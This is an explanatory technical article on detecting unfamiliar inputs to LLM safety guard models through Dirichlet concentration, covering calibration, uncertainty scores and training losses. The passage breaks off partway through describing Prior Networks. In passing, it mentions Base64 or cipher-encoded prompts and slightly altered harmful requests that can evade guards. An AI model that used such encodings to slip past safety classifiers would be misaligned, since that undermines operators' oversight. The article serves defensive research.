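# Dirichlet concentration as a signal of unfamiliar inputs to AI safety classifiers

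## Safety classifiers, their probabilities and inputs they were not trained on

Evidential deep learning methods make a classifier output a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, instead of the single set that an ordinary classifier outputs. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its total concentration measures how tightly the distribution gathers around one list. A low total can be a sign that an input is unlike the classifier's training data. This is useful to operators of AI systems, who place safety classifiers between users and language models, because users send text that no developer anticipated.

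### Guard models

A guard model here means a safety classifier, built on a language model, that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe the usual routine. The guard receives only the user's text when classifying a prompt, and both that text and another language model's answer when classifying a response. Most guards first choose between safe and unsafe, and name a category of harm from a fixed list only if they choose unsafe. The application using the guard then decides whether to refuse the request, cut off the answer or pass the case to a human reviewer.

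The prompt and the response in one conversation can have different safety labels. In the sample code for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user asks how to steal money and the assistant declines to help. The expected output labels the prompt unsafe and the response safe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a harmless question about pesticide toxicity gets an answer that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

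According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Meta set the pattern for safety classifiers in 2023 with Llama Guard, an instruction-tuned language model that sorts prompts and responses by a list of risks. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text (NVIDIA, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*). Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) followed with Qwen3Guard, which has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard dates from June 2026 and has 4 billion parameters. Researchers still compare new guards with two older ones, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the research institute Ai2. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards from nine families, including both of these.

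Several recent guards take the operator's written policy as part of their input. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents an open-weights model with 3 billion parameters whose users phrase each safety concern as a yes/no question. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 accepts custom criteria and, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, returns either a fast yes/no score or a full reasoning trace. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in text before it gives a label. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for new harms or subtle domains, and where speed matters less.

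Other classifiers output scores instead of generating text. PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi, returns scores between 0 and 1 for several categories in one pass. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) call this type a "decision model" in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. HaloGuard 2.0 and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard attach a small classification layer to a language model and score every token of a response as it appears, so the application can stop it partway through.

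### From logits to one probability

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how well that token continues the text. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. A guard that answers in text makes its verdict by this same next-token prediction, at the position where the label belongs. Since the vocabulary contains a great many tokens besides the two labels, developers usually keep the two label logits, discard the rest and apply softmax to the pair:

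p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The label words vary (Liu and colleagues list "safe" and "unsafe", "harmful" and "unharmful", and "yes" and "no"), but the arithmetic is the same. *Shieldstral* (2026) applies it to "yes" and "no" and classifies content as a violation when the score is above 0.5. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the same procedure for ShieldGemma. An unsafe logit of 12 and a safe logit of 10 give a score of 0.88. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same score, because it depends only on the difference between them. A score of 0.5 means the two logits are equal.

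This step discards the total probability that the guard gave to the two labels. Suppose that softmax over the whole vocabulary gives "unsafe" and "safe" a probability of 0.45 each. The guard is then very likely to produce a label, but is evenly split between the two. If it instead gives them 0.0005 each, nearly all the probability is on other tokens, as might happen if the input had derailed the guard from the labelling task. Both cases come out as 0.5. Shieldstral, for example, is trained over the full vocabulary, which pushes probability onto the correct label and away from all other tokens, but its score in use depends only on "yes" and "no".

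Not every guard follows the two-token recipe exactly. For Llama Guard 3, Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* takes the probability of the first generated token as the "unsafe" score. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which covers Google's guard for images, adds two adjustable numbers:

p(yes) = (exp(LL(yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(yes)/T) + exp(LL(no)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood of a token, T is a temperature and α is a small constant (unrelated to the α_k of a Dirichlet distribution, though it plays a similar role). When T is 1 and α is 0.01, probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" give a score of 0.89. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 have the same ratio, but the score falls to 0.63 because α is now larger than either probability. The formula thus pulls the score towards 0.5 when neither label is likely. But the result is still a single number, so a reader who sees 0.63 cannot tell which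 of several causes produced it.

HaloGuard 2.0 has an added layer that outputs a safe/unsafe probability directly, so it has no vocabulary to discard. Its stopping rule relies on these probabilities and flags a response as soon as one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

### What calibration promises

Thresholds of this kind are easier to justify if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Confidence here is the probability of the label the classifier chose, so in a two-class problem it runs from 0.5 to 1. For example, a prompt with p(unsafe) = 0.1 receives the verdict "safe" with a confidence of 0.9.

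The common measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts predictions into confidence bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Take a made-up guard and 100 labelled prompts, with bins of width 0.1, three of which contain any predictions:

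| Confidence bin | Prompts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 25 | 0.56 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 25 | 0.76 | 17 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.25 × 0.00 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%. This guard is overconfident, which Liu and colleagues found to be common in real guards.

A guard can have a low ECE and still be useless as a filter. If 75% of the prompts in a test set are safe, a guard that returns "safe, 0.75" for every prompt has an ECE of zero but cannot separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. Calibration is a property of averages over a particular set of inputs, so it does not show whether any single input resembles that set. If the traffic changes, a guard can lose its calibration even though its weights stay the same.

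### Two prompts that both score 0.5

A prompt might ask, without context, at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous. Lenin and colleagues mention overdose thresholds as something a nurse may legitimately ask about, but a person in crisis may ask the same question in the same words. Suppose expert reviewers would mark half of such prompts unsafe. A score of 0.5 is then correct, and training the classifier on ten thousand more examples should not change it. Uncertainty that more training data would not remove is called aleatoric uncertainty.

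The second prompt, written in Amharic, asks for a bread recipe. It goes to a guard whose safety training contained no Amharic, and the guard again returns 0.5. (Amharic is not among the twelve languages NVIDIA lists as supported for Nemotron 3.5.) Any Amharic speaker could see that the request is harmless, and a few thousand labelled Amharic prompts would probably move the score close to 0. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more relevant data. An unfamiliar format can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues include prompts that attackers have encoded in Base64 or with a Caesar cipher, which hide the words a guard would normally respond to.

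The two cases call for different treatment. The painkiller question needs a policy decision or more context from the user, and more data will not settle it. The Amharic prompt needs a translation, a different guard or new training data. An operator who sees only the scores cannot tell the cases apart. Correcting the scores afterwards cannot help either, because both are 0.5 and any formula that takes only the score as input returns the same output for both.

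The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the input and policy the guard is given. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that has only just begun, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. No amount of training data would let a guard determine which, so the uncertainty at that token is aleatoric, but it may be gone twenty tokens later. A more detailed policy can likewise remove the uncertainty about a borderline prompt. The Amharic case is different because the information is missing from the training set, not from the input or the policy.

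The example is also a favorable case, because nothing in the two-token formula makes an unfamiliar input score 0.5. The logits for the Amharic prompt could also be far apart, and the guard would then assign a probability of 0.99 to either token. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, names overconfident predictions on unfamiliar data as a main obstacle to using deep learning where safety is critical. An operator who sends every score near 0.5 to a reviewer would miss these predictions.

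### Near and far, and how to score a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. "Near" and "far" describe how different it is. A question that uses a slang name coined last month for a familiar drug is near, because only the name is new and the language, topic and form of the request all occur in training. A block of Base64 is far from a training set of plain English sentences. Researchers have not agreed on a distance at which near becomes far, and they generally draw the line through their choice of test sets. Near inputs tend to be harder to detect, and they matter a great deal for safety because a slightly altered harmful request may keep its meaning while evading the classifier.

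A guard model's "training data" can mean either the enormous general collection of text used to train the underlying language model or the much smaller set of safety-labelled examples the developer then used to fine-tune it. Amharic may well occur in the first but not the second. Even for a supported language, the safety examples can differ from how people write. NVIDIA states that all the human-written prompts for Nemotron 3.5 are in English and that Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. A Thai teenager's slang is therefore a plausible near-OOD input for a guard that officially supports Thai.

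An OOD detector gives each input a score, which is higher for less familiar inputs. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. If three familiar prompts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD prompts score 0.5 and 0.9, there are six ways to pair an OOD prompt with a familiar one. The OOD prompt scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

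AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. If one prompt in a thousand is OOD, most of the alarms from a detector with an excellent AUROC can still be false.

### A distribution over probabilities

With two classes, an ordinary guard outputs a single value of p(unsafe) between 0 and 1. A second-order distribution spreads weight over all the values in that range. For the painkiller prompt, the weight could gather tightly around 0.5, which would mean that the guard's training supports an even split. For the Amharic prompt, it could spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would mean that the training supports no value over any other. Both distributions average 0.5, so the verdict would be the same, but their spread would distinguish the two prompts. Only experiments can show whether a trained network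 produces a wide spread for inputs it has not learned about.

This idea predates deep learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a reasoner assign belief to a set such as "safe or unsafe" without dividing it between the two members. This distinguishes ignorance from an even split of belief. Audun Jøsang's subjective logic later expressed this as an "opinion", made up of a belief in each class and an uncertainty value that together add up to 1, and mapped each opinion to a Dirichlet distribution. The painkiller prompt might receive 0.49 for safe, 0.49 for unsafe and 0.02 for uncertainty, while the Amharic prompt would receive 0, 0 and 1.

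## What each concentration value says about a classifier's probabilities

In Dirichlet form, the opinion about the painkiller prompt is (50, 50), and the empty opinion about the Amharic prompt is (1, 1). These numbers are concentration parameters, one for each class. An operator can use them to calculate both the usual probability and the spread around it.

### The Dirichlet distribution and its two-class form

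A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has K concentration parameters, α_1 to α_K, all greater than zero. It spreads weight over the simplex, the set of all possible class-probability vectors. With two classes the simplex is the line from 0 to 1. With three it is a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty in one class. The density at a point (p_1, …, p_K) is

f(p_1, …, p_K) = Γ(S) / (Γ(α_1) × … × Γ(α_K)) × p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

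S is the total concentration, the sum of all the α_k. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The fraction in front only scales the total weight to 1, so the shape comes from the powers α_k − 1. Two short formulas cover most uses:

mean of p_k = α_k / S

variance of p_k = m_k (1 − m_k) / (S + 1), where m_k is the mean

The mean of the Dirichlet distribution serves as the ordinary class probability. Multiplying every α_k by ten leaves the mean unchanged but narrows the distribution. For a class with a mean of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 when S, the sum of the α_k, is 2, 0.15 when S is 10, and 0.05 when S is 100.

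The two-class Dirichlet is the Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to p^(α_unsafe − 1) × (1 − p)^(α_safe − 1), where p is p(unsafe). Each pair of α values below lists the unsafe class first.

The parameters can also be read as counts. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of evidential deep learning, derives this reading from Bayes' rule. Suppose a statistician starts from (1, 1) and collects reviewers' labels for copies of one prompt. Each "unsafe" label adds 1 to α_unsafe and each "safe" label adds 1 to α_safe. The pair is (50, 50) after 49 labels of each kind, and (1, 99) after 98 "safe" labels and no "unsafe" ones. Evidential deep learning therefore calls α_k − 1 the evidence for class k. But a neural network computes the α_k for a new prompt from its text in one pass, without counting any labels, so an output of (1, 99) is not necessarily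 as trustworthy as 98 real labels.

### Four shapes on the line from 0 to 1

At (1, 1) both powers are zero and the density is flat. Every value of p(unsafe) is as likely as any other.

The density at (50, 50), which suits the painkiller prompt, is a narrow hump around 0.5, with about 95% of the probability between 0.40 and 0.60.

At (0.01, 0.01) the powers are negative, so the density grows without limit towards both ends. About 95% of the weight lies within 0.01 of either 0 or 1, and only about 2% lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the mean is still 0.5.

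A confident "safe" verdict such as (1, 99) corresponds to a distribution with its peak at 0 and a mean of 0.01. Its total concentration S is 100, the same as for (50, 50). A high S can therefore indicate either a clear verdict or a well-understood borderline case, and an operator needs the mean to distinguish them.

### Scores for lack of knowledge

A detector has to reduce the distribution to one number. The simplest choice is vacuity, K/S. Vacuity is the uncertainty in a subjective-logic opinion, where the belief in class k is that class's evidence divided by S. Concentrations of (50, 50) give a belief of 49/100 in each class and a vacuity of 2/100, the same opinion as in the painkiller example.

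The belief and vacuity formulas make sense only if every α_k is at least 1. At (0.01, 0.01) the evidence is negative, each belief is −49.5 and the vacuity is 100. Standard evidential learning excludes such values by making the network output non-negative evidence and adding 1. Tsiligkaridis (2019), in *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, does this because values below 1 concentrate the distribution at the corners and edges of the simplex. For these models, (1, 1) is the most uncertain output possible. The notation is worth checking before copying the vacuity formula, because Ulmer and colleagues print it as K divided by the sum of (α_k + 1), which equals K/S only if their α_k means the evidence.

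Differential entropy measures how evenly the density covers the simplex:

differential entropy = ln B + (S − K) ψ(S) − Σ (α_k − 1) ψ(α_k)

B is the inverse of the fraction in front of the density. ψ is the digamma function, the slope of ln Γ, and standard numerical libraries include it. The flat distribution has the highest value, but that maximum is 0 with two classes and −0.69 with three, so values from models with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

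Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions the Dirichlet allows:

mutual information = Σ (α_k / S) × [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(S + 1) − ln(α_k / S)]

Entropy is measured here in nats because the logarithms are natural. The first term is 0.693 nats for all three symmetric pairs, which is the entropy of an even split between two classes. The second term, the average entropy, varies. At (50, 50), nearly every allowed prediction is close to an even split, so the average is 0.688 and the difference between the two terms is 0.005. At (1, 1), the average is 0.5 and the difference is 0.193. At (0.01, 0.01), nearly every allowed prediction is close to certain, so the average is 0.016 and the difference is 0.677.

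| (α_unsafe, α_safe) | Mean | Variance | Differential entropy | Mutual information | K/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.0025 | −1.58 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.193 | 1 |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.245 | −93.7 | 0.677 | 100 |
| (1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −3.61 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

All the scores rise from (50, 50) to (1, 1). From (1, 1) to (0.01, 0.01), variance, mutual information and K/S keep rising as the weight moves to the ends, but differential entropy drops to −93.7, far below its value for the confident verdict. A detector based on differential entropy would therefore rank (0.01, 0.01) as the most familiar of the four inputs, while one based on any of the other scores would rank it as the least familiar.

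The scores disagree less about (50, 50) and (1, 99). Vacuity is the same for both, but variance is about 25 times as high for (50, 50), and differential entropy and mutual information are also higher. These three scores therefore pick up some aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information and vacuity always rank two outputs the same way when the outputs have the same mean.

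### A flat distribution for unfamiliar inputs

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes three shapes that a classifier's Dirichlet distribution should take. It should have a sharp peak at one corner of the simplex for a clear familiar input, have a sharp peak in the middle for an ambiguous familiar input, and be flat for an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Malinin and Gales justify the flat shape by the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all sets of class probabilities as equally likely when there is no reason to prefer any of them. Their Prior Networks learn this shape by training on examples of OOD inputs with a target concentration of 1 for every class.

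Ulmer and colleagues show the intended behavior on a small scale. They trained an evidential network on petal measurements from three species of iris and tested it on three points. For a flower where two species overlap, the network put its density between those two species. For a point far from all the training flowers, the density was almost uniform, whereas an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks still put more probability on two of the species. The three points were chosen for illustration, so they show only that the behavior is possible. Ulmer and colleagues also warn in their survey that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for behaving this way.

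In Malinin and Gales's experiments on standard image sets, the choice of score made little difference. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with street-view house numbers as the OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.982 for the entropy of the mean prediction and 0.985 for differential entropy. They attributed the small difference to the data, which contains few ambiguous images. They then trained and tested on handwritten digits with strong random noise added, using characters from other alphabets as the OOD inputs. The AUROC for differential entropy was still 0.998, but for mutual information it fell from 0.995 without noise to 0.223, so the noisy digits usually scored as less familiar than the foreign characters.

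The table above suggests how that could happen. Prior Networks allow concentrations below 1, and if the noisy digits often received several concentrations that low, their mutual information would have gone up and their differential entropy down. Safety data contains many borderline cases, so the noisy digits are probably a better guide to how a guard model would behave than the clean photographs.

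### Weight at every corner

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, object that a flat distribution is too similar to what a network produces for ambiguous familiar inputs. Their example has three classes and a total concentration of 102 in both cases:

| Concentrations | K/S | Differential entropy | Mutual information |
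|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01, 101.98), confident | 0.029 | −199.1 | 0.0008 |
| (34, 34, 34), ambiguous | 0.029 | −3.45 | 0.0097 |

A later Prior Network loss, from 2019, sets a target concentration of 100 for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others, so with three classes the total S is 102. If the labels for some kind of input split evenly three ways, the average target is (34, 34, 34). This ambiguous input has the same S as a confident one with concentrations (100, 1, 1), but about 1.2 times the mutual information.

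This alone does not show that anyone would confuse the ambiguous input with an OOD one, because a flat three-class Dirichlet has a mutual information of 0.265, still 27 times higher than the ambiguous input's. The objection also depends on trained networks lowering S for difficult familiar inputs, and Nandy and colleagues provide evidence that they do. They used low total concentration to pick out misclassified images among familiar ones, and the 2019 method reached an AUROC of 0.887 on CIFAR-10 and 0.731 on CIFAR-100. An operator who reads low S as a sign of an OOD input would therefore also flag many hard but familiar inputs.

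Their remedy is to push the concentrations for OOD inputs past the flat state, to well below 1 for every class. A difficult familiar input at (10, 10, 10) has a mutual information of 0.03, while an OOD input has 0.10 at (3, 3, 3) and 0.84 at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

Lowering the OOD target in the 2019 loss from 1 to 0.1 did not achieve this. The networks often gave an OOD image some concentrations above 1 and others below, and AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the OOD data fell from 0.838 to 0.804. Nandy and colleagues instead set α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k, and added a term to the training loss that acts on the logits directly:

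familiar inputs: cross-entropy with the true label − (λ_in / K) × Σ sigmoid(z_k)

OOD inputs: cross-entropy with an even split − (λ_out / K) × Σ sigmoid(z_k)

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for putting too little probability on the target. The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the sum of the two lines, with a weight on the second. A positive λ_in rewards large logits for familiar inputs, and a negative λ_out rewards negative logits for OOD inputs. A logit of 5 corresponds to a concentration of 148, and a logit of −5 to 0.007. The sigmoids are used instead of S, which is simpler, because S has no upper limit and would outweigh the cross-entropy. In practice, using S also made the training loss numerically undefined.

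The AUROC values below compare three versions of an image classifier, all of which had out-of-distribution (OOD) images in their training data. Each value uses mutual information as the score and is an average over three runs.

| Familiar data, OOD test data | 2019 loss, flat target | New loss, λ_out positive (flat) | New loss, λ_out negative (corners) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
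| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | 0.822 | 0.818 | 0.853 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100, STL-10 | 0.893 | 0.950 | 0.968 |
| TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The corner version did best in every row, but where the gains over the 2019 loss were large, most of the improvement came with the new loss rather than the corners. The cleanest comparison keeps λ_in at 0.5 and changes only λ_out, from 0 to −0.49. On CIFAR-100, this change raised AUROC from 0.936 to 0.945 against TinyImageNet and from 0.962 to 0.968 against STL-10.

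Nandy and colleagues argue that AUROC doesn't show the main benefit, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. To measure that distance, they took two scores for each image (the highest class probability and a transformed differential entropy), fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group of images, and computed the divergence between misclassified familiar images and OOD ones. With TinyImageNet as the OOD data, the divergence on CIFAR-10 was 1.5 for the flat version of the loss and 2.1 for the corner version. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.8 for the flat version and 44.5 for the corner version. A wide gap makes it easier to set a threshold that still works when the traffic changes slightly.

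The benefit thus appears to grow with the number of classes, which is consistent with the formulas. With 100 classes, mutual information is 0.42 for a flat Dirichlet and can rise to 4.61 when the probability mass is at the corners of the simplex. With two classes, it is 0.19 and can rise to 0.69. A guard that only chooses between safe and unsafe therefore has the least room to gain. It also cannot reuse the published settings, because Nandy and colleagues set λ_out to 1/K − 0.5, which is zero when K is 2.

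Other results from the same experiments matter to anyone building a detector:

- Differential entropy stops working as a score once a network has learned the corner shape. On CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet its AUROC was 0.060, since confident familiar images and OOD images both get very sharp distributions.
- The corner version still lowered S for familiar images that it misclassified. Low total concentration picked these out with an AUROC of 0.899 on CIFAR-10.
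- A plain two-way classifier, trained only to separate familiar images from OOD ones, beat the corner version on CIFAR-10 against STL-10 (0.937 to 0.853). It did much worse on CIFAR-100 against a set of texture photographs (0.654 to 0.852).
- A standard evidential network, which saw no OOD images in training, reached 0.891 on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet. The highest class probability of an ordinary classifier gave 0.889.

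### What the corner state means

Suppose a reviewer labels one copy of a prompt "unsafe", and a statistician updates each of the four distributions by adding 1 to α_unsafe. The guard itself doesn't do this, but the update shows what each distribution implies.

| Before the label | Mean before | Mean after one "unsafe" label |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| (1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
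| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.99 |

From the corner state, a single label almost settles the matter, because the distribution implies that reviewers would agree almost unanimously on this prompt but leaves open which label they would choose. If the first reviewer answered "unsafe" and a second answered "safe", the pair would become (1.01, 1.01), which is practically the flat state. Statisticians have long treated the limit of (0, 0), called Haldane's prior, as one possible description of ignorance.

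The Amharic bread recipe fits this description. But if someone asked the painkiller question in Amharic, reviewers would split. A guard that cannot interpret Amharic cannot distinguish the two requests, so an output of (0.01, 0.01) would wrongly imply that reviewers agree about the painkiller question. The flat state also involves an assumption, because it puts half its weight on values of p(unsafe) between 0.25 and 0.75. That would mean reviewers disagree substantially about half of all unfamiliar prompts.

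Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that a score for epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the distribution is uniform, because a uniform distribution usually represents complete ignorance. In their view, a two-point distribution, with all its weight on 0 and 1, represents considerable knowledge because it rules out every value in between. Mutual information fails their requirement because it peaks at the two-point distribution. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that a score based on variance fails in the same way. With two classes, that score is 0.5 for the two-point distribution and 0.17 for the uniform one.

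Wimmer and colleagues also want the score to rise whenever a distribution spreads out while its mean stays fixed. The strict form of this requirement conflicts with the first one. If we replace each value p drawn from the flat distribution by 1 with probability p, and by 0 otherwise, the mean stays the same, the spread increases, and the result is the two-point distribution. A score that meets the strict requirement must therefore be higher for the two-point distribution than for the flat one, so no score can meet both requirements.

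*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives uncertainty scores from a chosen loss, a rule for penalizing predictions, instead of looking for one correct score. It calculates the expected loss when outcomes follow the model's own predictions and the true class probabilities are the forecast being assessed. This expected loss splits into an epistemic term, an aleatoric term and a bias term. With the logarithmic loss, the epistemic term is exactly mutual information, and other losses lead to other published scores. On this account, the scores disagree because they come from different losses, and a developer should choose the loss that suits the decision.

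The bias term measures how far the model's average prediction is from the true probabilities, so nobody can compute it from the model's output alone. If a guard returns (1, 99), the mutual information is 0.004 and the vacuity is 0.02, even when every reviewer would mark the prompt unsafe.

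## Training a classifier to output concentrations

Cross-entropy depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. For a prompt labelled "unsafe", outputs of (9, 1) and (90, 10) both have a loss of 0.105. Ordinary training therefore leaves the total concentration S undetermined, as Malinin and Gales pointed out in 2018. A developer who wants S to reflect familiarity can penalize evidence for wrong classes, train on out-of-distribution examples with flat targets, or make the evidence depend on an estimate of the density of training data near the input.

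### Evidence from the output layer

The term "evidential deep learning" comes from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018). The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the softmax at the end of the network with a function that never goes below zero. Its outputs are the evidence values e_k, one per class.
2. Add 1 to each value to get the concentrations, α_k = e_k + 1.
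3. Train on ordinary labelled examples with the loss and penalty below.
4. In use, take the mean as the class probabilities and the vacuity as the uncertainty.

Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU for the first step, which turns every negative number into zero. If both of a guard's logits are negative, the evidence is (0, 0) and small changes to the weights make no difference, so the network learns nothing from that example. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that most recent work prefers softplus, ln(1 + e^z), or the exponential function, which did best in one comparison. The choice also sets the scale of S. For a logit of −3, both give evidence of about 0.05, but for a logit of 5, softplus gives about 5 and the exponential gives about 148.

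The loss for one example is

Σ (y_k − α_k / S)² + Σ α_k (S − α_k) / (S² (S + 1))

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the squared error of the mean prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, added up over the classes. Sensoy and colleagues proved that each class's variance term is smaller than its error term, so fitting the label takes priority over narrowing the distribution. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but these gave excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

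The penalty measures how far the evidence for wrong classes moves the distribution away from the flat one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Before computing it, the training code sets the concentration of the labelled class to 1, so evidence for the correct class costs nothing. With two classes the penalty is

ln α_wrong − (α_wrong − 1) / α_wrong

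Its weight is t/10 in training epoch t, capped at 1, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The slow start prevents the network from settling on the flat distribution for examples that it gets wrong early but could learn later. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few epochs. After three epochs the weight would be 0.3, so a guard developer would need to make it increase faster.

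Here is the loss for a prompt labelled "unsafe", with the penalty at full weight. As before, the unsafe class comes first in each pair.

| Evidence | Concentrations | Error | Variance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | (9, 1) | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.036 |
| (2, 6) | (3, 7) | 0.980 | 0.038 | 1.089 | 2.107 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.667 |

The first two outputs both have an S of 10, but the second has a loss almost 60 times as high because it has evidence for the wrong class. If the network cannot learn to recognize the prompt as unsafe, it can still cut the loss from 2.107 to 0.667 by reducing its evidence to zero.

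### Evidence without a ceiling

When there is no evidence for the wrong class, the two-class loss simplifies to 4 / (S (S + 1)), which is 0.036 when S is 10 and 0.0004 when S is 100. The loss keeps falling however large S becomes, and the penalty does not stop this because it does not apply to the labelled class. The gains soon become tiny, so the final S depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and any limit on the size of the weights. An S of 500 in one guard and 50 in another may mean only that the first was trained for longer.

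Gao and colleagues describe a variant called Relaxed-EDL that drops the variance term to reduce overconfidence. It also replaces the 1 added to each evidence value with an adjustable number. If that number stays at 1, the loss in the same case becomes 2/S², which still has no minimum.

Borderline prompts have the opposite problem. Many would get high vacuity even though the training data covers them well. Suppose reviewers label half of all painkiller questions unsafe. With the penalty at full weight, the average loss over these labels is lowest at concentrations of about (1.12, 1.12), where vacuity is 0.89. This is close to the flat (1, 1) output meant for unfamiliar prompts and far from (50, 50). With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best output is (2.8, 2.8) and vacuity is 0.36. Sensoy and colleagues intended something like this, since they wanted total evidence to shrink to zero for any example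 the network cannot classify correctly.

The loss also contains no term for inputs outside the training set. The classifier therefore gives them low evidence only if they happen to lack the patterns that produce evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, later researchers found that the standard method lowers confidence near the boundary between classes but leaves it high on out-of-distribution inputs.

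The original experiments looked more promising. Sensoy and colleagues trained a small evidential network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on images of letters. They also trained one on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) and tested it on the other five. On both sets of unfamiliar images, the entropy of the mean prediction was closer to its maximum than with any rival method, including an ensemble. Accuracy on familiar images was 99.3% for the digits, against 99.4% for an ordinary network, and 83% for the five photograph classes, against 76%. When they gradually rotated a handwritten 1, the ordinary network classified it with high confidence as a 2 and then a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

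These results are curves for the unfamiliar images alone, with no AUROC, so they don't show how well the scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They also use entropy instead of vacuity, to allow comparison with methods that have no vacuity. Nandy and colleagues later measured this separation on CIFAR-10, where a standard evidential network did only slightly better than an ordinary network scored by its highest class probability.

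This approach is attractive mainly because it needs no data beyond the usual labels and, as Ulmer and colleagues note, most evidential methods take about as much compute to run as a single softmax network.

### Targets for familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Prior Networks give the developer direct control over S by specifying a target Dirichlet distribution for every training example. The procedure is:

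1. Collect labelled familiar examples and a separate set of OOD examples, which need no labels.
2. For a familiar example, set the target to β + 1 for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, where β is a large number chosen by hand. With β at 99, the target for an unsafe prompt is (100, 1).
3. For an OOD example, set the target to 1 for every class.
4. Train the network to minimize the KL divergence between its output and the target, with a chosen weight on the OOD examples.

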